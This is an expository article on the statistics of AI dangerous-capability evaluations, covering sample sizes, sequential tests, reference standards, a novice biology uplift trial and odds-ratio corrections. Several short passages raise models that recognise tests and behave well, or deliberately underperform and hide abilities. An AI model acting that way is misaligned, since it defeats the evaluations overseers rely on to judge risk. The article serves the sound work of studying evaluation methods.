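Kaur defines an evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given budget. For a benchmark, the best possible evidence of safety is a clean run of the largest affordable size, N. If a developer wants the odds of danger to fall to a fraction τ of their earlier value, a clean run can achieve this only when the elevated harm rate is above approximately

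−ln τ/[N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials and an acceptable rate of half the elevated one, the boundary for halving the odds is about 0.000014. Below it, no affordable clean run is enough. Above it, Kaur's formula gives the number of trials needed:

| What a clean run should achieve | Elevated rate 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of danger | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
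| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight evaluation suites Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard when the harm rate is 1%, but none is large enough when the rate is 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520, they would have only a 23% chance.

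The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost. A developer could perhaps afford a million short prompts, but probably not a thousand attempts at a task that takes several hours. If testers count partial successes, the rate rises and a smaller sample may be enough.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs can be too rare to show up in ordinary tests and still occur once many people use the model. At a rate of one in 100,000, for example, a million requests would produce about ten harmful outputs. The paper estimates how often a model would produce such outputs by using a deliberately unsafe version of it, which takes fewer samples than testing the original repeatedly. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and it relies on another language model to recognise the harmful outputs.

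Kaur shows that a developer who minimises expected loss should set τ to 1/(R × O), where R is how many times as bad it is to release a dangerous model as to delay a release unnecessarily, and O is the odds of danger before the test. If R is 100 and the odds start out even, τ is 0.01. Reaching that value takes 9,204 clean trials at an elevated rate of 0.001.

If the base rate is 1%, though, the odds start at 1 to 99, τ is 0.99, and about 21 clean trials are enough. Almost nobody would accept 21 prompts as a safety test, but the rule allows it because the low base rate nearly meets the requirement before any testing. Two people who apply Kaur's formula correctly could therefore demand very different numbers of trials, depending on how dangerous they thought the model was beforehand.

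### Discrimination matters more than success rate

The same calculation works for other ways of testing. If a skilled red-teamer adapts each attempt to the model's earlier answers, a successful campaign counts as a flag, and the calculation again depends on the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Kaur calculates the evidence in a failed attempt for several procedures, using invented rates for the campaigns.

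| Procedure | Success rate against a dangerous model | Success rate against an acceptable model | Bits if nothing succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 72.19 |
| 1 campaign | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.17 |
| 5 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.10 | 15.85 |
| 5 campaigns | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.92 |

The single campaign has the same rates as test A, so it provides the same 3.17 bits of evidence as a clearance from test A. It would take about 4,400 prompts to provide as much. The campaigns in the last row succeed just as often against dangerous models, but they also usually succeed against acceptable ones, so five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the better procedure.

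Red-teamers commonly report only the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour. Kaur's comparison shows that this isn't enough to interpret a failure. Testers would have to measure one rate on a model known to have the capability and another on a model known to be acceptable, and Kaur concedes that the second is especially hard to estimate.

A hundred messages from an expert, each building on the last, count as one campaign, not a hundred trials. Repeating the campaign means starting over with a different operator or random seed.

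### Prompts that resemble one another

The figure of 0.77 assumes that the 520 trials are independent. In practice, people write many prompts from the same few templates, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse its close relatives. Kaur adjusts for this with the design effect, a correction from survey research:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit from the rule of three rises from 0.57% to 1.1%, and the likelihood ratio weakens from 0.77 to about 0.87. Kaur calls this a rough correction and recommends a model that allows the harm rate to vary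 between prompts.

Some evidence suggests that repeated answers to one prompt are highly correlated. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested models on each prompt three times. No failure occurred in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, while several prompts produced a failure every time. If results depended entirely on the prompt, 52 prompts with ten answers each would count as only 52 trials, and the upper limit would be nearly 6%.

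Repeating a prompt still helps in judging that prompt correctly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, agreed 92.5% of the time with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. But for estimating the harm rate across all prompts, a new prompt is usually more useful than another answer to an old one.

Testers therefore have to report what they counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to Claude 2 produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur notes that the testers collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The published count gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. It doesn't give the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

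Results can also depend on each other because one flaw affects the whole test, and the design effect misses this. The 100,000 prompts in the table supposedly carry 72 bits, enough to divide the odds of danger by more than a billion billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the prompts couldn't draw out the behaviour from any model, a dangerous model has at least a 1% chance of a clean run. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below about 0.01, which limits a clean run to about 6.6 bits however many prompts the testers add. A model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout would limit the evidence in the same way. Kaur acknowledges this possibility and argues that it would lower her ceiling.

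### The chosen rates and the conditions of use

Kaur's likelihood ratio also depends on the two harm rates she compares, though changing the acceptable rate affects it only modestly. Even if an acceptable model never produced the behaviour and an elevated-risk model produced it at a rate of 0.001, 520 clean trials would give a ratio of 0.59.

The elevated rate matters more. Suppose we think a dangerous model is equally likely to have a rate of 0.001 or 0.01. The chance of a clean run is then the average of 59% and 0.5%, or about 30%, and the likelihood ratio against an acceptable rate of 0.0005 falls to 0.39. The clean run nearly rules out the rate of 0.01 but is only weak evidence against 0.001. A calculation with a single pair of rates therefore shows how well a test excludes models at only one level of danger, so a developer should show the calculation for several.

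Neither change helps if the test prompts differ from real use, because a clean run puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real conversations. On a standard measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real questions. As Kaur says, this difference is a weak criticism by itself, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. She adds that she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

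Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove more general limits in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. If a model will work in several environments that have nothing in common, the number of tests has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of environments. When the environments overlap heavily, testers can draw cases from a mixture of them and reweight the results, which takes far fewer tests. No such reduction is possible for a claim that a model never fails on any case in a huge structured family, such as every possible combination of instructions, because all of its failures could lie in a small set that nobody tested. Wu and colleagues show that testing from the outside can't generally rule this out without some assumption about how the model works.

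The mathematics in Kaur's preprint is elementary, as she says herself, and easy to check. Her harm rates are less certain because she took them from sparse published estimates. The table of required sample sizes is useful for planning if a developer has good reasons for the harm rate it enters and for treating the trials as independent.

### When a developer can declare a capability absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, on the site of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives a formal rule for interpreting a clean run. The developer first chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, and assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high. It then runs n independent trials and counts the successes. If so few successes would be very unlikely at p₀, the developer rejects the assumption and concludes that the true rate is below p₀. "Absent"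 therefore means that the model succeeds less often than p₀, and it may still succeed occasionally.

With p₀ at 1% and a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the capability absent, the developer needs 299 trials without a success. Allowing one success raises the number of trials to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

The number of trials should also give a safe model a good chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a success, but a model with a rate of 0.5%, which is also below the threshold, has only a 22% chance. Allowing up to two successes in 628 trials raises the 0.1% model's chance to 97%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive power curves, which show the chance of passing at each true rate. They report that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative findings at the thresholds implied by the accompanying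 policy claims.

Developers can save trials by checking the evidence as it comes in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when the ratio is high or low enough. Suppose we compare a true rate of 0.1% with one of 1% and accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. Each trial without the behaviour multiplies the ratio in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each trial with the behaviour divides it by 10. We declare the capability absent when the ratio reaches 19 and stop the test as a failure when it falls to 1/19.

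A model that never succeeds passes after 326 trials. If it succeeds once, it needs 580 unsuccessful attempts in total to pass, while two successes near the start end the test at once. If the true rate is 0.1%, a standard approximation gives an average of about 390 trials, compared with 628 for a fixed test. This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's finding that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

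The savings depend on setting the stopping rule in advance. A developer who calculates an ordinary 95% limit after every trial, and stops as soon as it looks good enough, has more than a 5% risk of error, because every check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper ways to test language models, also says that stopping early requires a valid sequential rule and that the savings vary with the difficulty of the decision. A model close to the threshold can take many trials to classify. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, construct confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often testers look at the results. They use earlier models' answers to choose the questions that should narrow the range fastest.

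A developer who tests for several capabilities needs a stricter standard for each. Under the Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply, the developer divides the permitted risk by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, the permitted risk for each falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the clean run required at a 1% threshold grows from 299 trials to 528.

A count of successes still ignores how close the model came. If one model fails all 299 attempts at the first step and another fails them all at the last, their clean runs carry the same number of bits in these calculations. The second model is more worrying, though, because a slightly better method of testing might turn some of its failures into successes. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers an argument from inability good evidence for systems with low enough capabilities,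 but says that confidence in it should fall as results approach a danger threshold. A developer can help readers judge how close a model is by reporting how far each attempt got.

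## What counts as a true positive

To measure a test's sensitivity, its false-positive rate, or anything calculated from the two, we have to know which of the tested models are really dangerous. The reference standard is the best available way to find out the true answer. For many cancers, it is a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue. For Finley's tornado forecasts, it was a report of a funnel cloud.

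Catastrophic misuse has no such standard, because testers cannot let people attempt it to see whether a model helps. They rely instead on trials in which people attempt harmless tasks with and without AI, on expert judgement, and on records of actual incidents.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory methods, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

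The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The odds ratio for finishing with AI is therefore

(4/73)/(5/71) = 0.78

The standard error of the odds ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/4 + 1/73 + 1/5 + 1/71), or about 0.69, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 0.20 to 3.0. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's odds of success to a fifth or tripling them. The interval is this wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the odds ratio would have been 1.2.

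Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish, or about 45 people in all. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

We can treat these chances as the trial's sensitivity. Suppose an AI counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds of success. The trial's sensitivity is then 0.36, and its false-positive rate is at most 0.05, the significance level the researchers chose. A negative result multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. If the threshold is a tripling instead, a negative result multiplies them by about 0.28. A negative result from test A multiplies them by 0.11, so an eight-week laboratory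 trial would give weaker evidence of safety than the kind of test we might want to check against it.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. If we treat the uncertainty as a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the probability that AI at least doubled the success rate is about 13%. The same data would therefore support a positive label if any improvement counted as dangerous, but a negative label if the threshold were a doubling.

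The yes-or-no outcome also missed some progress. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded and 55.3% of those without it, though chance could explain the difference. When Hong and colleagues split the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Success in the laboratory also depended on a cut-off, which the researchers changed after the trial but before learning who was in which group. They lowered the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure because they had given participants too little material to reach it.

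Shortly before the trial began, Ho and Berg (2025) explained in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, why a trial like this can overstate or understate the danger. It may overstate the danger if its tasks are too easy or if it supplies a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, and it may understate the danger because real attackers may have more time and motivation than the participants. Hong and colleagues' participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

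We also can't tell from the trial which models were dangerous, because participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and there was only one result for the whole group. The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just placed under stricter protections, and the Gemini 2.5 series. Google had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level. We can't use the group result to determine whether either company was right.

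### Expert judgement

Experts can consider the dangerous activity itself, which no trial can include. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but beginners would still need practical skills. Some of its mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work.

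A model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The experts were most confident about non-novices, so their ratings don't establish whether the model had crossed that threshold.

The system that experts examine may also differ from the one the developer releases. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning. Its scores on some questions then fell below those of o3, an older model.

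Hong and colleagues' trial offers a rare check on expert predictions. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group reaches only about 13%, so chance does not plausibly explain the shortfall from 27%. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that using expert judgement as a reference standard could produce many false positives.

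Experts can make the opposite mistake if they overlook a way of causing harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions a developer must defend before treating failure on a test as evidence of safety. The testers must have considered every relevant route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability. The test task must also be necessary for the harm, so that a model that fails it can't cause the harm another way. If any of these assumptions is wrong, testers may classify a dangerous model as harmless. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by people, but they don't see how anyone could for a model acting on its own, which might find routes people wouldn't notice or deliberately do badly on the test.

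If the experts' opinion helped decide the verdict, a developer can't use that opinion to check the verdict, because the two will agree whether or not the experts were right.

### Real incidents

An attack would be the most direct evidence of danger, but it would come too late to guide the release decision. The absence of attacks is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack from 0.1% to 1%. A year without an attack would have a likelihood ratio of 0.990/0.999, or about 0.991, so it would take about 77 years without one to halve the odds that the model was dangerous. Safeguards would weaken this evidence further, because a dangerous model with good safeguards might never contribute to an attack. If an attack did happen, investigators would still have to determine whether the attacker could have carried it out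 without the model.

Incidents are more informative when a failure is common enough to observe and mild enough to survive. In its online model reports, Anthropic (2026) says that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low" because a series of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

Developers can also observe some dangerous capabilities in their own work. Anthropic treats a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, caused by AI, as one sign that AI has automated its research. It also gives models engineering problems that its staff have already solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, well below the 85% that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach. The 85% is a judgement, because Anthropic had no such model to test, but if it is wrong, the company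 could find out by watching how its own work changes. Nobody could safely correct a test for biological weapons in this way.

### Models that developers have treated as positive

Without a reference standard, the closest we have to a list of dangerous models is a list of those developers have treated as dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards under which the company released Claude Opus 4 that May, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Its policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches the capability threshold or if the company hasn't yet established that the model is far enough below it. Undecided cases therefore get the same treatment as positive ones. Anthropic added that it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

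In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met its definition of High. It gave the same explanation for GPT-5 Thinking. In February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model was capable enough. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* says that the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High. The newer model therefore counted as a positive and the earlier one as a negative, although OpenAI did not claim that the newer model had definitely crossed the threshold.

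OpenAI used firmer wording for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns developing new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as positive for CB-1 and negative for CB-2. Experts who tested it for CB-2 found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature and made errors that non-expert users didn't notice.

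| Date | Model | Developer | Capability | Treated as | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Positive | Yes |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry | Positive | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | OpenAI | High in biology and chemistry | Positive | Yes |
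| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | High in cybersecurity | Positive | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Critical in cybersecurity | Positive | No |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | CB-1, known weapons | Positive | Yes |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | CB-2, new weapons | Negative | Not applicable |

Astra is the only model here whose developer said it had reached the level in question, and even that is a company's judgement of its own product. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic still concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

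The labels also depend on one another. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as positive for CB-1 because it is broadly as capable as earlier models that the company had conservatively treated as positive. It gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released in October 2026, the same CB-1 label after automated tests alone. It put Haiku below CB-2 because it had judged more capable models to be below that threshold. If an early label was wrong, later ones based on it may be wrong too, so a longer table wouldn't necessarily contain more confirmed positives.

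### The case for precaution

Anthropic argues that applying the protections early gave it time to develop, test and refine them before they were needed. OpenAI argues that its previous models were already close to the High threshold and that each later improvement looked small. If it had waited for one model to stand out clearly from the last, several small improvements could have crossed the threshold unnoticed.

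Ho and Berg examined how well the tests available in mid-2025 supported such decisions. Of the eight companies they reviewed, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they had tested for biological risk. Among the others, the most common tests were sets of questions that a computer could mark. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

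Models soon approached perfect scores on most of the published question sets. On the hardest, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But Ho and Berg doubt that people could turn such answers into a weapon. They consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous. The question sets resemble test C in this respect.

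Other tests were hard to interpret because the companies published little about them. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, for example, Anthropic set one threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. Ho and Berg point out that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but the published description didn't give the range of possible scores.

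Sceptics of biological risk from AI argue that written tests leave out hands-on skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg think these objections have some force, but suspect that people overstate the importance of hands-on skill. They conclude that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still consider Anthropic largely justified in activating its protections, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger. Hong and colleagues later addressed the objection about hands-on skill by putting novices in a laboratory, but they provided the laboratory, so their trial didn't test whether novices could get access to one.

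These positions are consistent. A developer can reasonably protect a model that has, say, a 20% chance of being dangerous. (Whether it should depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.) But the label "positive" then means only that the developer decided to take care, and the model is still probably harmless. If ten models each had a 20% chance, we would expect two to be dangerous. A perfect test would flag those two, and anyone who treated the developers' labels as the truth would conclude that it had missed the other eight. A test that flagged every model would appear to have 100% sensitivity.

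### A perfect test and an imperfect standard

The damage is greater when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models are dangerous, a base rate of 1%. Our reference standard correctly labels all 100 as positive, but it also wrongly labels 5% of the 9,900 harmless models, or 495. A perfect test flags exactly the 100 dangerous models. Compared with the standard, its sensitivity appears to be

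100/(100 + 495) = 16.8%

The other 83% of the models that the standard labels dangerous are actually safe, so a perfect test appears to miss them. In general, a perfect test's apparent sensitivity equals the standard's positive predictive value, so it falls as dangerous models become rarer. With the same standard, it would be 69% if one model in ten were dangerous and 95% if half were.

The next table shows what happens to tests A, B and C at a base rate of 1%, assuming that their errors are unrelated to the standard's:

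| Test | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity | False-positive rate (true and apparent) | True odds ratio | Apparent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 81 | 2.8 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 81 | 8.4 |
| C | 0.988 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 81 | 1.4 |

The false-positive rates don't change, because every model that this standard labels negative really is harmless. The odds ratios fall sharply and no longer match. Test B now looks three times as good as test A and six times as good as test C.

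A reference standard that also misses dangerous models is worse. If we labelled the 10,000 models using trials as weak as Hong and colleagues', they would identify about 36 of the 100 models that doubled a novice's odds of success and could wrongly label up to 495 others as dangerous. With all 495 mislabelled, a perfect test would appear to have a sensitivity of about 7%, because it would flag only 36 of the 531 models labelled dangerous.

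If we knew the standard's error rates, we could correct for them, but a small mistake in those rates can change the result a lot. Suppose test A's apparent sensitivity is 0.23 and the standard labels 5.95% of all models positive. If we correctly assume that the standard mislabels 5% of harmless models, we recover test A's true sensitivity of 0.90. Assuming 4% instead gives 0.49, and assuming 6% gives a negative number of dangerous models.

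The calculations also change if the test and the standard make the same mistakes, perhaps because both measure textbook knowledge that is of little use in a laboratory. A test that flagged the 100 dangerous models and the 495 harmless ones that the standard mislabels would agree with the standard on every model. It would appear perfect, but only 17% of the models it flagged would be dangerous.

### Estimating error rates without a standard

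Latent-class methods can estimate a test's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They infer the hidden true state from the pattern of agreement between tests. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough if we apply both to two populations with different base rates.

To see how it works, suppose that two tests have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂. If their errors are independent, the share of models that both tests flag is

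πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂

We can write similar formulas for the shares of models that only the first test flags, only the second flags and neither flags. The four shares add up to one, so each population gives us three independent numbers. One population isn't enough, because there are five unknowns: the base rate and two rates for each test. A second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its base rate. We then have six numbers, which is enough to solve for the six unknowns.

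Suppose we run tests A and B on 1,000 older models, 10% of them dangerous, and 1,000 newer ones, half of them dangerous. We would expect these counts:

| Population | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 46 | 134 | 15 | 805 |
| Newer models | 226 | 274 | 30 | 470 |

Test A flags 180 of the older models and test B flags 61. If their results were unrelated, we would expect them to flag about 11 of the same models, but they share 46. In this method, we attribute the excess to the hidden danger that both tests detect. We can then recover the two base rates and all four error rates from the eight counts, apart from rounding, without labelling any models. A second solution swaps "dangerous" and "harmless", but we can discard it if we know that the tests do better than chance.

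The method assumes that a dangerous model missed by one test is no more likely to be missed by the other, and that a harmless model flagged by one is no more likely to be flagged by the other. If both tests flag the 100 dangerous models and the same 495 harmless ones, they agree on every model, and the method wrongly estimates that both tests are perfect and that 5.95% of models are dangerous. Two tests and two populations provide only enough data to estimate the unknowns, with none left over to reveal the mistake. More tests or populations would provide a partial check.

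Dangerous-capability tests are unlikely to meet this condition. Developers often use the same question sets, and a model that hides its ability may do so on every test. Errors on a written exam and a laboratory trial would probably be less closely related than errors on two written exams. The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful if the newer harmless models are more capable than the older ones. In any case, there are too few frontier models for reliable estimates.

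Latent-class methods are better suited to the classifiers that screen users' requests. A developer could run two classifiers on thousands of requests from ordinary accounts and thousands from accounts under suspicion, where harmful requests should be more common. The developer would still have to check whether users in the second group disguise their requests, because disguises could lower both classifiers' sensitivity in that group and make them miss the same requests.

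## Estimating accuracy from a handful of known positives

Suppose a developer can trust its labels, which it usually can't, but only three of the labelled models are dangerous. If the test flags all three, its observed sensitivity is 100%, but its true sensitivity could be much lower.

If the true sensitivity is s and the results are independent, the chance of three flags out of three is s³. Setting this to 5% gives the exact one-sided 95% lower limit:

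s = 0.05^(1/3) = 0.37

A test that missed half of all dangerous models, as test B does, would flag all three one time in eight. If the test had flagged only two of the three, the lower limit would be 14%.

To show that sensitivity is at least 90%, we need enough known positives that a test with 90% sensitivity would have less than a 5% chance of flagging them all. That takes 29 positives, the smallest n for which 0.9^n is below 0.05, or 46 if the test misses one. When there are no misses, the rule of three approximates the upper limit on the miss rate as 3/n, but with only three known-positive models that limit is 100%, so we need the exact formula. A test with a true sensitivity of 95% has only a 23% chance of flagging all 29 positives, so a good test can easily fail this standard.

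Only the number of labelled positives determines how precisely we can estimate sensitivity. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about scanners, programs that search the records of AI tests for signs that something went wrong. With 100 labelled positives and a true sensitivity of about 0.85, the paper estimates a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points. It also notes that rare positives are hard to collect by random sampling. At a base rate of 1%, a developer would have to label about 10,000 cases to find 100 positives.

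### When no dangerous model was missed

If the test is also run on 20 harmless models and flags one of them, the two-by-two table has 3 hits, no misses, 1 false alarm and 19 correct clearances. The odds ratio is (3 × 19)/(0 × 1), which is infinite, and so is its standard error.

Glas and colleagues mention the usual way round this, which is to add 0.5 to every cell:

odds ratio = (3.5 × 19.5)/(0.5 × 1.5) = 91

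standard error of its logarithm = √(1/3.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/1.5 + 1/19.5) = 1.73

The estimate is 91, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 2,700. The test could therefore be anything from nearly useless to excellent, even though the estimate is close to test A's 81.

*Adding 0.5 to cells when calculating odds ratios*, a page from the British research unit MRC CBU, cites a proof that adding 0.5 minimises the bias in the logarithm of the odds ratio. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025) notes that some researchers add 1 instead. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* describes a correction for risk ratios that adds more to the larger group, in proportion to its share of the sample. In our table, this correction adds 0.13 to each cell for dangerous models and 0.87 to each cell for harmless ones.

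| Amount added | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to every cell | 538 | 0.7 to 390,000 |
| 0.5 to every cell | 91 | 3.0 to 2,700 |
| 1 to every cell | 40 | 2.9 to 550 |
| In proportion to group size | 255 | 0.8 to 79,000 |

Two of the four intervals include 1, the value for a worthless test. By choosing the correction, a developer could therefore make the same 23 results look like either good evidence that the test works or no evidence.

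Researchers also disagree about when to add anything. *MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyses microscope images of cells, adds 0.5 only when a table has at least one empty cell, because adding it to every small table moves the expected odds ratio away from 1 even when there is no real association. Adding 0.5 unnecessarily can also change an estimate a lot. In the table of 1,000 models with a single miss, it would lower test A's odds ratio from 81 to 57. *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs* (2026) advises against these corrections when combining studies, because they can introduce large biases, and offers a method that adds nothing to the data.

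### Exact intervals

For a single table, we can avoid the correction by counting combinations. The test flagged 4 of the 23 models, including all three dangerous ones. There are 8,855 possible sets of four, and only 20 contain all three dangerous models. A test that picked four models at random would therefore have a 20/8,855, or 0.2%, chance of catching all three, so this test very probably does better than guessing.

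The exact 95% interval for the odds ratio starts at 2.9, the value at which this result would have a 2.5% chance, still taking the four flags as given. It has no upper limit, because a table with no misses is compatible with even an enormous odds ratio. The lower end almost matches the one we got by adding 0.5, but that interval's upper end of 2,700 came entirely from the correction.

### How much the prior decides

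A Bayesian analysis gives a finite answer by starting from a prior for the sensitivity. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which counts as if it were a set of earlier test results. The table shows what four priors imply after three real hits.

| Prior | Average sensitivity before | Average after | 95% probability that sensitivity is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sensitivity equally likely | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
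| Jeffreys prior | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Worth ten positives, five of them flagged | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Worth ten positives, nine of them flagged | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The developer in the last row could report a sensitivity of 92%, but its estimate before any testing was already 90%. The first two priors are both supposedly neutral, yet they give lower limits that differ by nine percentage points.

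*Put the odds on your side* (2018) points out that adding 0.5 to each cell gives a variance that approximates the one from the Jeffreys prior. But the approximation is poor when a cell is empty. In our example, the full Bayesian calculation gives a standard deviation of 2.5 for the logarithm of the odds ratio, compared with the 1.73 above. The interval of 3 to 2,700 is therefore too narrow even for someone who accepts the prior.

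Epidemiologists have the same problem when few people in a study have a disease. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, warn that standard methods can then produce impossibly large odds ratios and that most studies have ignored this. They review alternatives, including exact methods, Bayesian methods and Firth's penalty, which for a single two-by-two table amounts to adding 0.5 to each cell.

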